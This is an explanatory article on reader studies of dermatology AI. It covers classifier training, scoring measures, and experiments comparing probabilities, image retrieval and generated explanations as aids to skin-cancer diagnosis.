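# Experiments on clinicians and patients using AI to diagnose skin cancer and other skin conditions

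## Skin lesions, classifiers and how reader studies are scored

Doctors usually diagnose skin cancer by eye, then confirm it by examining tissue from the lesion under a microscope. Since about 2018, researchers have run experiments in which physicians, nurses and members of the public make the visual diagnosis with help from an image classifier, a program that assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis from a picture of the lesion. Most of these experiments are reader studies, in which people ("readers") diagnose a fixed set of images whose true diagnoses the researchers already know. "AI advice" is the general term for what the classifier shows the reader, such as a list of probabilities or a set of similar images.

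### The lesions and the decision

Melanoma arises from melanocytes, the skin's pigment cells. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) report in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* that it accounts for fewer than 5% of skin cancers in the United States but about 75% of skin cancer deaths. Early surgical removal can cure it, but early melanomas are also the most likely to look harmless. Basal cell carcinoma is far more common and rarely spreads to other organs, though it destroys surrounding tissue if untreated. Actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage, can progress to an invasive cancer. Some specialists regard it as a precursor rather than a cancer, but reader studies generally group it with the malignant lesions.

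Several benign lesions resemble these. The ordinary mole, or melanocytic nevus, is the main source of confusion with melanoma. Seborrheic keratoses, the wart-like growths of older skin, can also mimic melanoma when inflamed, so doctors often remove them to be sure. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes melanoma diagnosis as a balance between missing an early melanoma and excising too many benign nevi.

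Dermoscopy reduces both errors. The clinician looks through a lit magnifier that cuts glare from the skin and shows colours and structures below the surface. *Dermoscopy, with and without visual inspection, for the diagnosis of melanoma* (2018), a pooled analysis from the evidence-review organisation Cochrane, estimated that clinicians who saw the patient in person recognised 76% of melanomas by eye and 92% with dermoscopy added. For clinicians who worked from images, the estimates were 47% and 81%. The two pairs of figures come from different studies, so they are only loosely comparable, but the comparison matters here because readers in reader studies work from images and cannot touch the lesion or compare it with the patient's other moles.

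After examining a lesion, the clinician can excise it, monitor it or leave it alone. Monitoring means photographing the lesion again after some months and comparing the pictures. In one analysis that Pham and colleagues cite, 59.2% of the melanomas found during monitoring had not developed the usual melanoma features, and doctors detected them only by comparing images side by side. Readers can't make this comparison in a study that shows one picture per lesion.

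### How a classifier arrives at its probabilities

Training a classifier requires many images with trustworthy labels. The best-known public collection is HAM10000, short for "Human Against Machine with 10000 training images". *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes its 10,015 dermoscopic images, taken over 20 years at the Medical University of Vienna and at a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. The dataset's seven lesion classes covered more than 95% of the pigmented lesions that doctors at the two sites saw.

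| Class | What it contains | Images | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevus | Ordinary moles | 6,705 | Benign |
| Melanoma | Cancer of the pigment cells | 1,113 | Malignant |
| Benign keratosis | Seborrheic keratosis, sun spots, inflamed forms of both | 1,099 | Benign |
| Basal cell carcinoma | All pigmented forms | 514 | Malignant |
| Actinic keratosis | Also includes Bowen's disease, a cancer confined to the top layer of skin | 327 | Malignant |
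| Vascular lesion | Angiomas and small bleeds | 142 | Benign |
| Dermatofibroma | Benign fibrous growths | 115 | Benign |

The reference standard, the diagnosis treated as true, varies within the collection. Pathology reports supplied it for 53.3% of the images. For most of the others, either clinicians had followed a mole without seeing it change, or two experts had independently given the same unequivocal benign diagnosis. This is a reasonable compromise, since clinicians don't excise every harmless-looking mole, but it means that experts find the expert-consensus images easy. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler also removed blurred pictures, lesions without pigment and cases with an ambiguous pathology report.

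Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, trained a classifier on HAM10000 for what became one of the best-known reader studies. Their program was a convolutional neural network, a type of model that passes an image through successive layers of filters, and it had already had training on a large set of everyday photographs. The procedure, which is typical, ran as follows:

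1. The program takes in 32 labelled images at a time and computes seven raw scores for each, one per class.
2. A formula called softmax turns the seven scores into probabilities. For class *k* with score *z*, the probability is *e* to the power *z* for that class, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all seven classes.
3. A loss function measures the error, which is large when the correct class received a low probability. The researchers weighted the loss by class frequency, which keeps the 6,705 nevi from swamping the 115 dermatofibromas.
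4. The training algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights slightly so as to shrink the loss, and moves on to the next 32 images.
5. Training stops after 100 passes through the data, or earlier if results on images held back from training no longer improve.

Suppose an image receives invented scores of 2 for nevus, 1 for melanoma and 0 for each of the other five classes. Softmax converts these to 48.9% for nevus, 18.0% for melanoma and 6.6% for each remaining class, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. The literature calls these multiclass probabilities. Adding those of the three malignant classes gives a malignancy probability of about 31%. The same scores can therefore be reported as "most likely a nevus" or "nearly one chance in three of cancer", which are rather different pieces of advice.

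Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, the program cannot answer "none of these". A scar, or a tumour missing from the seven classes, still receives a full set of percentages. Pham and colleagues analysed the 2019 challenge run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a partnership that maintains a public image archive. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a set designed to reflect clinical variety, and diagnoses absent from training were especially difficult.

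### Sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy

The simplest way to score a reader or a classifier is to reduce each answer to cancer or benign and count. The numbers below are invented.

| True diagnosis | Answer: cancer | Answer: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers called cancer, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of benign lesions called benign, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 77.5%. Plain accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 76 of 100, or 76%. Plain accuracy can mislead when most lesions are benign. A reader who answered "benign" every time would miss every cancer but still have a plain accuracy of 80%, higher than that of the reader in the table. The balanced accuracy of a reader who did this would be 50%.

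Balanced accuracy is the share of images diagnosed correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. Answering "nevus" to every image in HAM10000, which has seven classes, would give a plain accuracy of 67% but a balanced accuracy of 14%. The 2018 ISIC challenge, which used HAM10000 for training, therefore ranked entries by balanced accuracy (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019, *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018*). The winning entry had a balanced accuracy of 88.5% and a plain accuracy of 85.1%. The fourth-place entry had a balanced accuracy of 85.6% and a plain accuracy of 89.6%, so it would have ranked above the winner on plain accuracy.

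Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold, the probability of malignancy above which a classifier labels a lesion as cancer. The invented lesion with a probability of 31% counts as benign at a threshold of 50% and as cancer at a threshold of 20%. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Physicians have thresholds as well, although they rarely state them. In a pooled analysis cited by Pham and colleagues, *Skin Cancer Diagnosis by Lesion, Physician, and Examination Type* (Chen, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 81.3% for melanoma, compared with 49.5% and 91.3% for primary care physicians. Part of the gap in sensitivity is skill, and part is probably primary care physicians' greater reluctance to call a lesion melanoma.

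### The usual reader study and its net gain

In the usual reader study, each reader diagnoses an image alone, sees the AI advice and then diagnoses the image again. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues gave their readers batches of 28 images, four from each of the seven classes. Because the classes are the same size, plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal within a batch. Cancer is also much more common in the batches than in HAM10000, with 43% of images malignant (12 of 28) compared with about 20%.

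Each reader serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill between readers do not distort the result. However, some readers would correct a few answers just by looking a second time, and the measured effect of the advice includes those corrections. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), a review of such experiments, lists a variant in which readers classified 35 images unaided and then 35 new ones with assistance, under a limit of 45 seconds. Using new images removes the benefit of a second look, but the two sets may differ in difficulty, and researchers cannot tell which answers the advice changed.

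The standard measure of benefit is the net gain, accuracy after seeing the advice minus accuracy before. Answers that were right both times count equally towards both accuracies and cancel out. Answers that were wrong both times count towards neither, even if the reader swapped one wrong diagnosis for another. Only the answers that crossed over remain:

**net gain = share of answers changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong**

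In another invented example, a reader gets 60 of 100 images right alone. After seeing the advice, the reader corrects 18 of the 40 wrong answers but changes 6 of the 60 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 72% (60 + 18 − 6), a net gain of 12 percentage points. A second reader who also starts at 60, corrects 12 answers and changes no right answers to wrong ones has the same net gain. The two results are not equally good for patients, because the first reader's six new errors may include a melanoma that the reader had recognised unaided. Studies that publish both the share of wrong answers corrected and the share of right answers made wrong are therefore more informative than studies that publish only the net gain.

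The net gain in this identity also depends on the reader's starting accuracy. The first reader corrected 45% of wrong answers and changed 10% of right ones to wrong. If a stronger reader, who starts with 80 right answers out of 100, responds to advice at the same rates, that reader corrects 9 wrong answers and loses 8 right ones, for a net gain of one. Experts can therefore gain less than weaker readers even if they treat the advice the same way, because they have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

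### From contests to collaboration

The first well-known studies compared classifiers with doctors, so they did not measure net gain. Esteva and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 129,450 images covering 2,032 skin diseases and compared it with at least 21 dermatologists on biopsy-proven images. For each image, the dermatologists chose between biopsy or treatment and reassuring the patient, which gave each of them a single pair of sensitivity and specificity. The researchers varied the network's threshold to plot a curve of such pairs, and most of the dermatologists fell below it. *Man against machine* (Haenssle and colleagues, 2018) compared a network with 58 dermatologists on 100 dermoscopic images. The dermatologists averaged a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 71.3%; at the same sensitivity, the network's specificity was 82.5%. Close-up photographs and clinical information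 raised the dermatologists' specificity to 75.7%, still below the network's.

These results established that a classifier could compete with doctors on selected images, but they did not show what would happen when a doctor used one. In 2020 Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues argued that research should move from competition to collaboration, and much of it did. Researchers continued to use the 2018 ISIC test images to study this. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) includes a reader study in which 41 clinicians diagnosed them with and without help from PanDerm. PanDerm is a foundation model, a large network that its developers first trained on about two million unlabelled skin images and then adapted to particular tasks. Alone, PanDerm diagnosed 81% of the images in that study correctly.

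Luc Thomas, a dermatologist at Claude Bernard University Lyon 1, told HMP Global Learning Network, in *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, that most earlier tests of AI against physicians had been "kind of unfair to human beings", since they did not resemble a consultation with a real patient. He and his coworkers built a broader, harder test, reported in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026). It had 1,117 cases with clinical photographs, dermoscopic images and patient details, and deliberately included rare and atypical tumours. The test was taken by 652 physicians, some more than once, on 100 cases at a time. Three AI systems also took it: a convolutional network of the older kind, PanDerm with dermoscopic images only, and PanDerm with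 clinical photographs and patient details added. The main measure was the share of correct diagnoses across nine categories.

| Physicians or model | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with under 3 years' experience | 68.2% |
| PanDerm, all information | 66.3% |
| Physicians with under 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
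| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |

The 68.2% figure presumably describes physicians with one to three years' experience, since those with less than a year scored much lower. PanDerm's score with images only was not statistically different from that of physicians with three to ten years' experience. Experts outscored PanDerm by a statistically significant margin, but it was only two diagnoses in a hundred. The older network, from the generation that had outscored most dermatologists in 2018, scored lower than every group of physicians.

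The order changes when the question is only whether a lesion is malignant. PanDerm, using images only, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, against 0.65 for the physicians as a whole, and a specificity of 94% against 65%, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. Since balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, these figures imply a sensitivity of roughly 70% for the model and 65% for the physicians as a whole. The model thus cleared nearly all the benign lesions but missed about three cancers in ten, more than the most experienced physicians did. A clinic that wants to avoid needless biopsies has reason to care about the model's specificity, while one that fears missing melanomas has reason to prefer the experts.

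PanDerm performed worse when given the extra information that helps doctors. Anriot and colleagues suspect that the clinical photographs in the test, taken from further away, differed too much from the close-ups in the model's training data. They also noticed that many of the cancers both versions missed were on the palms and soles, which public image collections may underrepresent. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, adds that most of the physicians were French and few of the patients had darker skin.

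## Reader experiments comparing forms of AI advice

A classifier that has computed seven probabilities for a lesion can show all seven, a single probability of cancer, or pictures of similar lesions with known diagnoses. The main experiment in the 2020 study by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues is the best-known test of whether this choice matters.

### The 2020 experiment

The researchers ran the experiment online between May 2019 and January 2020 on DermaChallenge, a website from the Medical University of Vienna that turns diagnosis into a game and was designed mainly for phones and tablets. They recruited 302 readers from 41 countries through the International Society of Dermoscopy's mailing lists and social media posts. The readers included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents (doctors in specialist training) and 38 general practitioners. Readers reported their experience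 with dermoscopy, and the researchers checked it with short screening tests.

The classifier was a ResNet34, a convolutional network with 34 layers. On the test images of the 2018 ISIC challenge, it had an accuracy of 80.3% and a balanced accuracy of 77.7%. Readers diagnosed images from the same test set in balanced batches of 28, answering before and after they saw one form of advice. A random procedure balanced the four forms of advice across the seven classes, and nearly every reader saw all four. The researchers excluded batches that scored below chance. They also counted only each reader's first five batches, so that the most active readers would not dominate the results. They collected 512 completed tests and 13,428 ratings.

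| Form of advice | What the reader saw | Mean time per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiclass probabilities from the classifier | A percentage for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 s | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| Malignancy probability from the classifier | One percentage, the total for the three malignant classes | 5.2 s | No improvement |
| Content-based image retrieval (CBIR) | The four most similar stored images from each class, with their diagnoses | 16.5 s | No improvement |
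| Multiclass probabilities from a human crowd | The share of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis | 4.5 s | Improved |

Readers took 5.6 seconds on average to answer unaided. The lists of probabilities added almost no time, while the similar images roughly tripled the time per lesion. The gain from the classifier's multiclass probabilities was 13.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 15.2).

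The crowd's percentages came from 511 people who had rated the test images in an earlier study. Readers also benefited from this advice, which suggests that a list of percentages is useful whether it comes from a program or a group of people. Crowd ratings would be hard to use in practice because a new patient's lesion would not already have been rated by hundreds of people.

Readers with the list averaged 77.0% accuracy, about the same as the classifier alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 77.7%. Balanced accuracy is the fair comparison because the batches were balanced. A person with no medical training who copied the top-ranked diagnosis every time would have scored about the same. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, an essay about the project, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler recall early results in which people with AI outperformed AI alone. The final averages don't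 show this advantage for individual readers.

### Matching the advice to the task

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues concluded that the form of advice should fit the task. Their readers had to choose one of seven diagnoses, so a list of the seven probabilities matched the task, while a probability of malignancy did not.

A classifier might give one lesion 60% for melanoma, 6% for basal cell carcinoma and 4% for actinic keratosis, and give another 5%, 61% and 4%. Both lesions would have a malignancy probability of 70%, even though the classifier favours melanoma for the first and basal cell carcinoma for the second. A reader with a perfect malignancy score and no other information would still have to guess among three diagnoses for the 12 malignant images in a batch of 28, and among four for the 16 benign ones. That reader could expect 8 right answers, or 29%, compared with 14% for guessing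 among all seven diagnoses.

Real readers know much more than that, which makes the result harder to explain. Seven classes form 21 possible pairs, and 12 of them combine a malignant diagnosis with a benign one, including the most important pair, melanoma and nevus. A reader unsure which of those two it is should benefit from a good malignancy score. The mismatch between score and task explains why the score would help less than the full list, but it doesn't fully explain why the score didn't help at all.

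Readers did respond to the malignancy probability. On average, they switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis at a cutoff below 25%, although nobody had told them to use a low cutoff or how accurate the classifier was. By Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), their cutoff was closer to the best available than 50% would have been. But a reader who abandons "nevus" because of a 30% score must still choose among three malignant diagnoses, and may choose the wrong one. This may partly explain why sensible reactions to the score produced no gain when readers were choosing among seven diagnoses.

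The same behaviour would suit biopsy decisions. If a clinic regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, it should perform a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 20%, because the expected harms of the two errors are equal at 20%. This calculation needs only the probability of malignancy, but a doctor would probably want the full list as well, because the type of cancer affects treatment.

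A malignancy score might plausibly work better than multiclass probabilities for biopsy decisions, but the 2020 study did not test this. The researchers ran a second-opinion experiment in which dermatologists chose between excision, monitoring and no intervention, but showed them only multiclass probabilities. A proper test would give both forms of advice for both diagnosis and biopsy decisions. It would support the suggestion if multiclass probabilities helped more with diagnosis and the malignancy score helped more with biopsy decisions.

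### How image retrieval works

The similar images came from the same network as the probabilities. Shortly before a network computes its class scores, it reduces the picture to a long list of numbers called a feature vector. These numbers measure how strongly the picture matches visual patterns learned in training, such as a brown mesh of pigment or a group of blue clods. To compare two pictures, the software calculates the cosine similarity of their vectors by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing the total by the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0) point in the same direction and have a similarity of 1, while (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) have a similarity of 0.1.

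An earlier test gave good reason to expect this kind of advice to help. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) tested retrieval without human readers on three image collections. For each test image, their program found the most similar stored images, whatever their diagnosis, and counted how many had each diagnosis. If four of five were melanomas, it estimated the probability of melanoma at 80%. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cancer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. With 16 retrieved images, the AUCs were 0.842, 0.806 and 0.852, practically equal to the 0.830, 0.810 and 0.847 from the network's ordinary softmax probabilities.

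Retrieval also partly addressed the problem of diagnoses missing from the training data, because a retrieval system can display any labelled image in its collection. When the researchers tested networks trained on three diagnoses on a collection with eight, retrieval from that larger collection roughly doubled their mean average precision (a score between 0 and 1), from 0.184 to 0.368 for one network and from 0.198 to 0.403 for the other. A network trained on the eight diagnoses scored 0.598. The researchers expected clinicians to do better with the pictures than a program that only counted labels, since a person can pick out the most relevant examples. They also thought that clinicians would know to ignore the advice if they saw that the retrieved images looked nothing like the lesion.

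### Why the similar images failed in 2020

Two years later, by contrast, the readers on DermaChallenge enlarged few of the thumbnail images, and fewer still as they worked through more cases. In an essay, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler attribute this to the mental effort of comparing the unknown lesion with many pictures, which are small on a phone, and working out a diagnosis from the resemblances.

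The design of the display probably mattered too. In the 2018 tests, the number of images shown from each diagnosis reflected the classifier's judgment, so a lesion shown with mostly melanomas was probably a melanoma. The 2020 display always showed four images from each of the seven classes, 28 in all, so readers had to judge which set of four looked closest to the lesion. The differences can be small. In the 2018 study, the average cosine similarity was 0.667 between images with the same diagnosis and 0.601 between images with different diagnoses.

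Experiments with other displays have had better results. For *How Users Perceive Content-Based Image Retrieval for Identifying Skin Images* (2018), Sadeghi, Chilana and Atkins recruited 16 graduate students with no expertise in dermatology. After a ten-minute tutorial, each student chose among four diagnoses for 20 lesions without help and for 20 lesions shown with the 15 most similar images from a collection of 1,021. Average accuracy was 51.6% without the images and 60.9% with them, and confidence rose slightly, from 3.47 to 3.70 on a five-point scale.

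With similar images, the students recognised more nevi (72 of 80, up from 50) and melanomas (49 of 80, up from 37), but fewer seborrheic keratoses (19, down from 29). This drop was not statistically significant, but Sadeghi and colleagues suspected that their collection held too few images of seborrheic keratosis for the program to retrieve. Showing a fixed number of images from every class, as in 2020, avoids that problem but hides how many of the most similar images belong to each class. Only four lesions appeared in both conditions, so part of the gain could reflect easier images.

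Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger gain in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*. They built a retrieval program that also takes in a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the network's classification. The map helped the program focus on the lesion. The share of the six nearest images with the correct diagnosis, averaged over the seven classes, rose from 65% to 81%.

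One expert and eight residents at the University Hospital Zurich diagnosed 100 images each. After a day's break they diagnosed the same images again, rotated by 180 degrees and shown alongside the six nearest images with their diagnoses. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. The readers corrected 224 wrong answers and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones.

This apparently better result isn't comparable with the 13-point gain from multiclass probabilities in 2020, because almost 80% of the Zurich test images were nevi, and answering "nevus" every time would have beaten the doctors' unaided average. Many of their unaided errors were false diagnoses of melanoma, which fell from 171 to 81 with the similar images. Missed melanomas also fell, from 21 to 14 out of 64, which is encouraging but based on few cases. The majority diagnosis among the six similar images was right for 89.2% of lesions,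 so the average reader would have done slightly better by always following it.

Sadeghi and colleagues and Gassner and colleagues both displayed the nearest images of any class, so readers could see at a glance which diagnosis dominated. This plausibly explains why CBIR helped in their studies, and it may help most when the images together suggest one diagnosis. But none of these studies varied that feature alone, and they also differed in their readers, images and screens. Neither Sadeghi nor Gassner and their colleagues included a list of probabilities for comparison, so their studies show that some forms of CBIR can help, but not that any form works better than such a list.

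Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues acknowledged that another version of CBIR might work. They cited pathology research in which tools that let doctors refine a search improved their experience of image retrieval and increased their trust in it. Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making*, attribute the difficulty to a "semantic gap", meaning that the features a program extracts from an image may not match what the image means to the viewer. A dermatologist might want lesions with the same pigment pattern and receive lesions of the same colour. Letting the dermatologist specify which results are relevant could narrow the gap, though it would add to the 16.5 seconds that retrieval already took.

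### Which answers the probabilities changed

The way readers changed their answers helps explain the advantage of the full list. In the 2020 experiment, readers who changed a diagnosis almost always switched to the classifier's top-ranked class. When they kept a diagnosis that differed from the top-ranked one, the classifier had usually ranked theirs second or third. Readers were also more likely to switch when the classifier gave the top class a much higher probability than their own first answer.

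Consider three invented cases in which the reader initially says "nevus" and the classifier prefers melanoma.

| Melanoma | Nevus | Rank of the reader's diagnosis | Gap | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 40% | Second | 6 points | Keep "nevus" |
| 58% | 22% | Second | 36 points | Less certain |
| 88% | 2% | Fourth | 86 points | Change to "melanoma" |

The list rates both the reader's own diagnosis and the classifier's top choice. A reader whose diagnosis ranks a close second learns that it is a serious candidate. Neither a malignancy probability nor a display of four images for every class provides this information.

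This pattern is only an association, because the researchers did not assign large and small gaps at random in this part of the study. It does not prove that the numbers themselves changed readers' answers. Large gaps presumably occur more often on lesions with clear features, and a reader taking a second look at a clear melanoma might have changed the answer anyway. In a separate arm of the study, the researchers deliberately altered the probabilities and readers followed the altered list to wrong answers, so the list evidently has some influence of its own.

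If readers react to gaps, the gaps need to be accurate. When a classifier shows 95% but is right only 70% of the time, readers will sometimes follow it when they should overrule it. In their 2026 review, Pham and colleagues raise a similar concern about overconfident output and list the way advice is presented as one factor behind the 2020 gains.

### What later studies have compared

Few experiments compare two forms of AI advice, partly because few researchers test clinicians with an AI tool at all. Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, examined papers on deep learning and melanoma from 2019 and 2023. Only 3 of the 37 papers from 2019 measured how dermatologists performed with and without AI, as did 3 of the 93 from 2023. Another 66 of the 2023 papers compared AI programs only with one another.

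The 2025 PanDerm study, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, tested multiclass probabilities again with a far stronger model. With PanDerm's help, clinicians' accuracy rose from 69% to 80% on the seven classes and from 69% to 83% for melanoma, so the format still works with newer classifiers. Their 80% was again no better than the model's own 81%. In another experiment, 37 readers chose among 128 skin conditions, and three dermatologists graded their leading diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 4. The average grade rose from 2.83 to 3.08 with PanDerm's help, while PanDerm alone received 3.6. The readers' gain was only about a third of the gap between them and the model, whereas with seven classes it was nearly all of the gap. The researchers attributed this to clinicians using the advice selectively. Neither experiment varied the display, so they don't show whether a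 short list of the top three or five diagnoses would help readers more than a probability for every class.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did compare formats directly. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the classifier's prediction with its confidence
- a heatmap marking the image areas that contributed most to the prediction
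- similar images carrying the predicted diagnosis
- a written explanation of the prediction from GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images

One group of 623 members of the public judged whether lesions in ordinary photographs were melanomas or nevi. Each person saw 12 images, and the researchers arranged for the classifier to be right on exactly 10. Their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each display.

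| Display | All images | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays rank in the same order in every column. Those that helped more when the classifier was right also did more harm when it was wrong, and written explanations had the strongest effect in both cases. They ranked first overall because the classifier was right five times in six. If people responded at the same rates to a weaker classifier, all four displays would lower accuracy once it was right less than about 61% of the time. The overall differences between displays are small and their confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking in the first column is less certain than the general pattern.

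Similar images helped in this experiment, although they had not helped in 2020. Every retrieved image had the predicted diagnosis, so the images supported one answer and readers did not have to infer a diagnosis from them. Readers also had only two possible answers to choose from, which makes any advice easier to use.

The 153 primary care physicians did best with the plain prediction and its confidence. They had a much harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for photographs covering 34 skin conditions, most of them not cancers. Without help, their leading diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Across all four displays, that figure rose by 21.5 percentage points, and the share of cases with the right diagnosis anywhere among the three rose by 43.5 points. Many physicians evidently added the right diagnosis to their list without putting it first. The ranking of the displays is uncertain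 because only about 38 physicians saw each one, and Xu and colleagues caution against comparing the two groups directly because their tasks differed. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and explanations from current models may be more accurate but may also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

Generated text can cite sources, so readers can check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested cited answers with 46 physicians in dermatology. The answers came from CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, repeats the search if the material seems insufficient, and writes an answer with citations. Each physician answered 16 written multiple-choice questions about skin disease, saw CORA's answers, judged whether each cited source supported them, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.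 Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

Physicians' responses to CORA's answers differed greatly depending on whether they thought the cited sources supported those answers. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases if they thought at least one source supported it, and in 17 of 50 cases if they did not. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. Checking sources was sensible, since CORA's answers were right more often when the sources supported them (92.9% compared with 65.8%), but it offered little protection when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

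Chanda and colleagues did not include a group that saw the same answers without citations, so the citations may not have caused these differences. For example, physicians already inclined to accept an answer may judge its sources more generously. The questions were also in writing, with no lesion to inspect, so the result is about generated advice in dermatology generally and is only indirect evidence about the visual diagnosis of skin cancer.

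## How experience and confidence changed the gain

The 13-point gain from multiclass probabilities in 2020 was an average over readers who ranged from beginners to dermatologists with more than ten years' practice. Tschandl and colleagues sorted the 302 readers into five groups by experience with dermoscopy and found that the net gain fell as experience rose. The correlation was weak (r = −0.18, 95% confidence interval −0.28 to −0.07), so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gain between readers.

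The groups differed more clearly in how often they changed their answers. The 49 readers with less than a year's experience changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the advice, while the 15 with more than ten years changed 14.7%. The pattern was similar in an earlier study, *Do physicians value decision support?* (Dreiseitl and Binder, 2005), in which 52 dermatologists rated 25 lesions and recommended excision or not before seeing a computer's recommendations. They switched in 24% of the cases where the computer disagreed with them, and the more experienced dermatologists switched slightly less often.

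### The gradient in other reader studies

Han, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Intelligence Dermatology*, trained a convolutional network on 220,680 images of 174 skin disorders. They asked 21 dermatologists, 26 residents and 23 members of the public to judge whether lesions were malignant, then let them revise their answers after seeing the network's results. On its own, the network did about as well as the residents and slightly worse than the dermatologists, according to ecancer's *New artificial intelligence system can empower medical professionals in diagnosing skin diseases*.

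The clinicians' sensitivity rose from 77.4% to 86.8%, and the public's from 47.6% to 87.5%. Han and colleagues report these gains as relative increases of 12.1% and 83.8%, which are easy to mistake for percentage points. The clinicians' specificity also rose slightly, so they did not find more cancers just by calling more lesions malignant. For the public, a rise in sensitivity alone does not rule this out.

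*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* divided the 41 clinicians who used PanDerm into three groups by competence. All three groups gained, and the least competent gained most.

| Classifier | Readers | Measure | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues' network | 23 members of the public | Sensitivity for cancer | 39.9 |
| Han and colleagues' network | 47 dermatologists and residents | Sensitivity for cancer | 9.4 |
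| PanDerm | 11 clinicians of low competence | Accuracy on seven diagnoses | 17 |
| PanDerm | 21 clinicians of medium competence | Accuracy on seven diagnoses | 12 |
| PanDerm | 9 clinicians of high competence | Accuracy on seven diagnoses | 6 |

A third study, *DermINO* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), found a large gain but reported little about how it varied with experience. It tested 23 dermatology image specialists, who had three years of clinical experience on average. They had 20 seconds to diagnose each of 119 dermoscopic images, and two weeks later they diagnosed the same images with predictions from a foundation model trained on 432,776 skin images. Their accuracy rose from 73.7% to 90.9%, while the model alone scored 95.8%. Every specialist saw the predictions in the second round, so some of the gain may come from having seen the images before. The researchers write that clinicians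 improved at all levels of experience, but their main text gives no figures for each level.

Radiology shows a similar pattern. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports the largest gains among trainees and other non-specialists. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports the same tendency, although many of the experience groups in its pooled studies contain only one reader.

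### Room to improve

As the net gain identity showed, weaker readers can gain more even if everyone treats the advice in the same way. The identity can also predict how much more. Suppose that a reader who disagrees with the classifier adopts its answer at a fixed rate, whether or not the classifier is right. The reader then gains from cases where only the classifier was right and loses from cases where only the reader was right. The difference between the shares of these two kinds of case equals the classifier's accuracy minus the reader's, because the cases that both got right cancel out. Therefore:

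**net gain = switching rate in disagreements × (classifier's accuracy − reader's accuracy)**

In a hypothetical example, a classifier is right 78% of the time, and users switch to its answer in half of their disagreements with it, whether or not it is right. Beginners who are right 54% of the time alone would gain 12 percentage points, half the gap between their accuracy and the classifier's. Experts who are right 74% of the time alone would gain 2 points, and experts who are right 82% of the time would lose 2 points.

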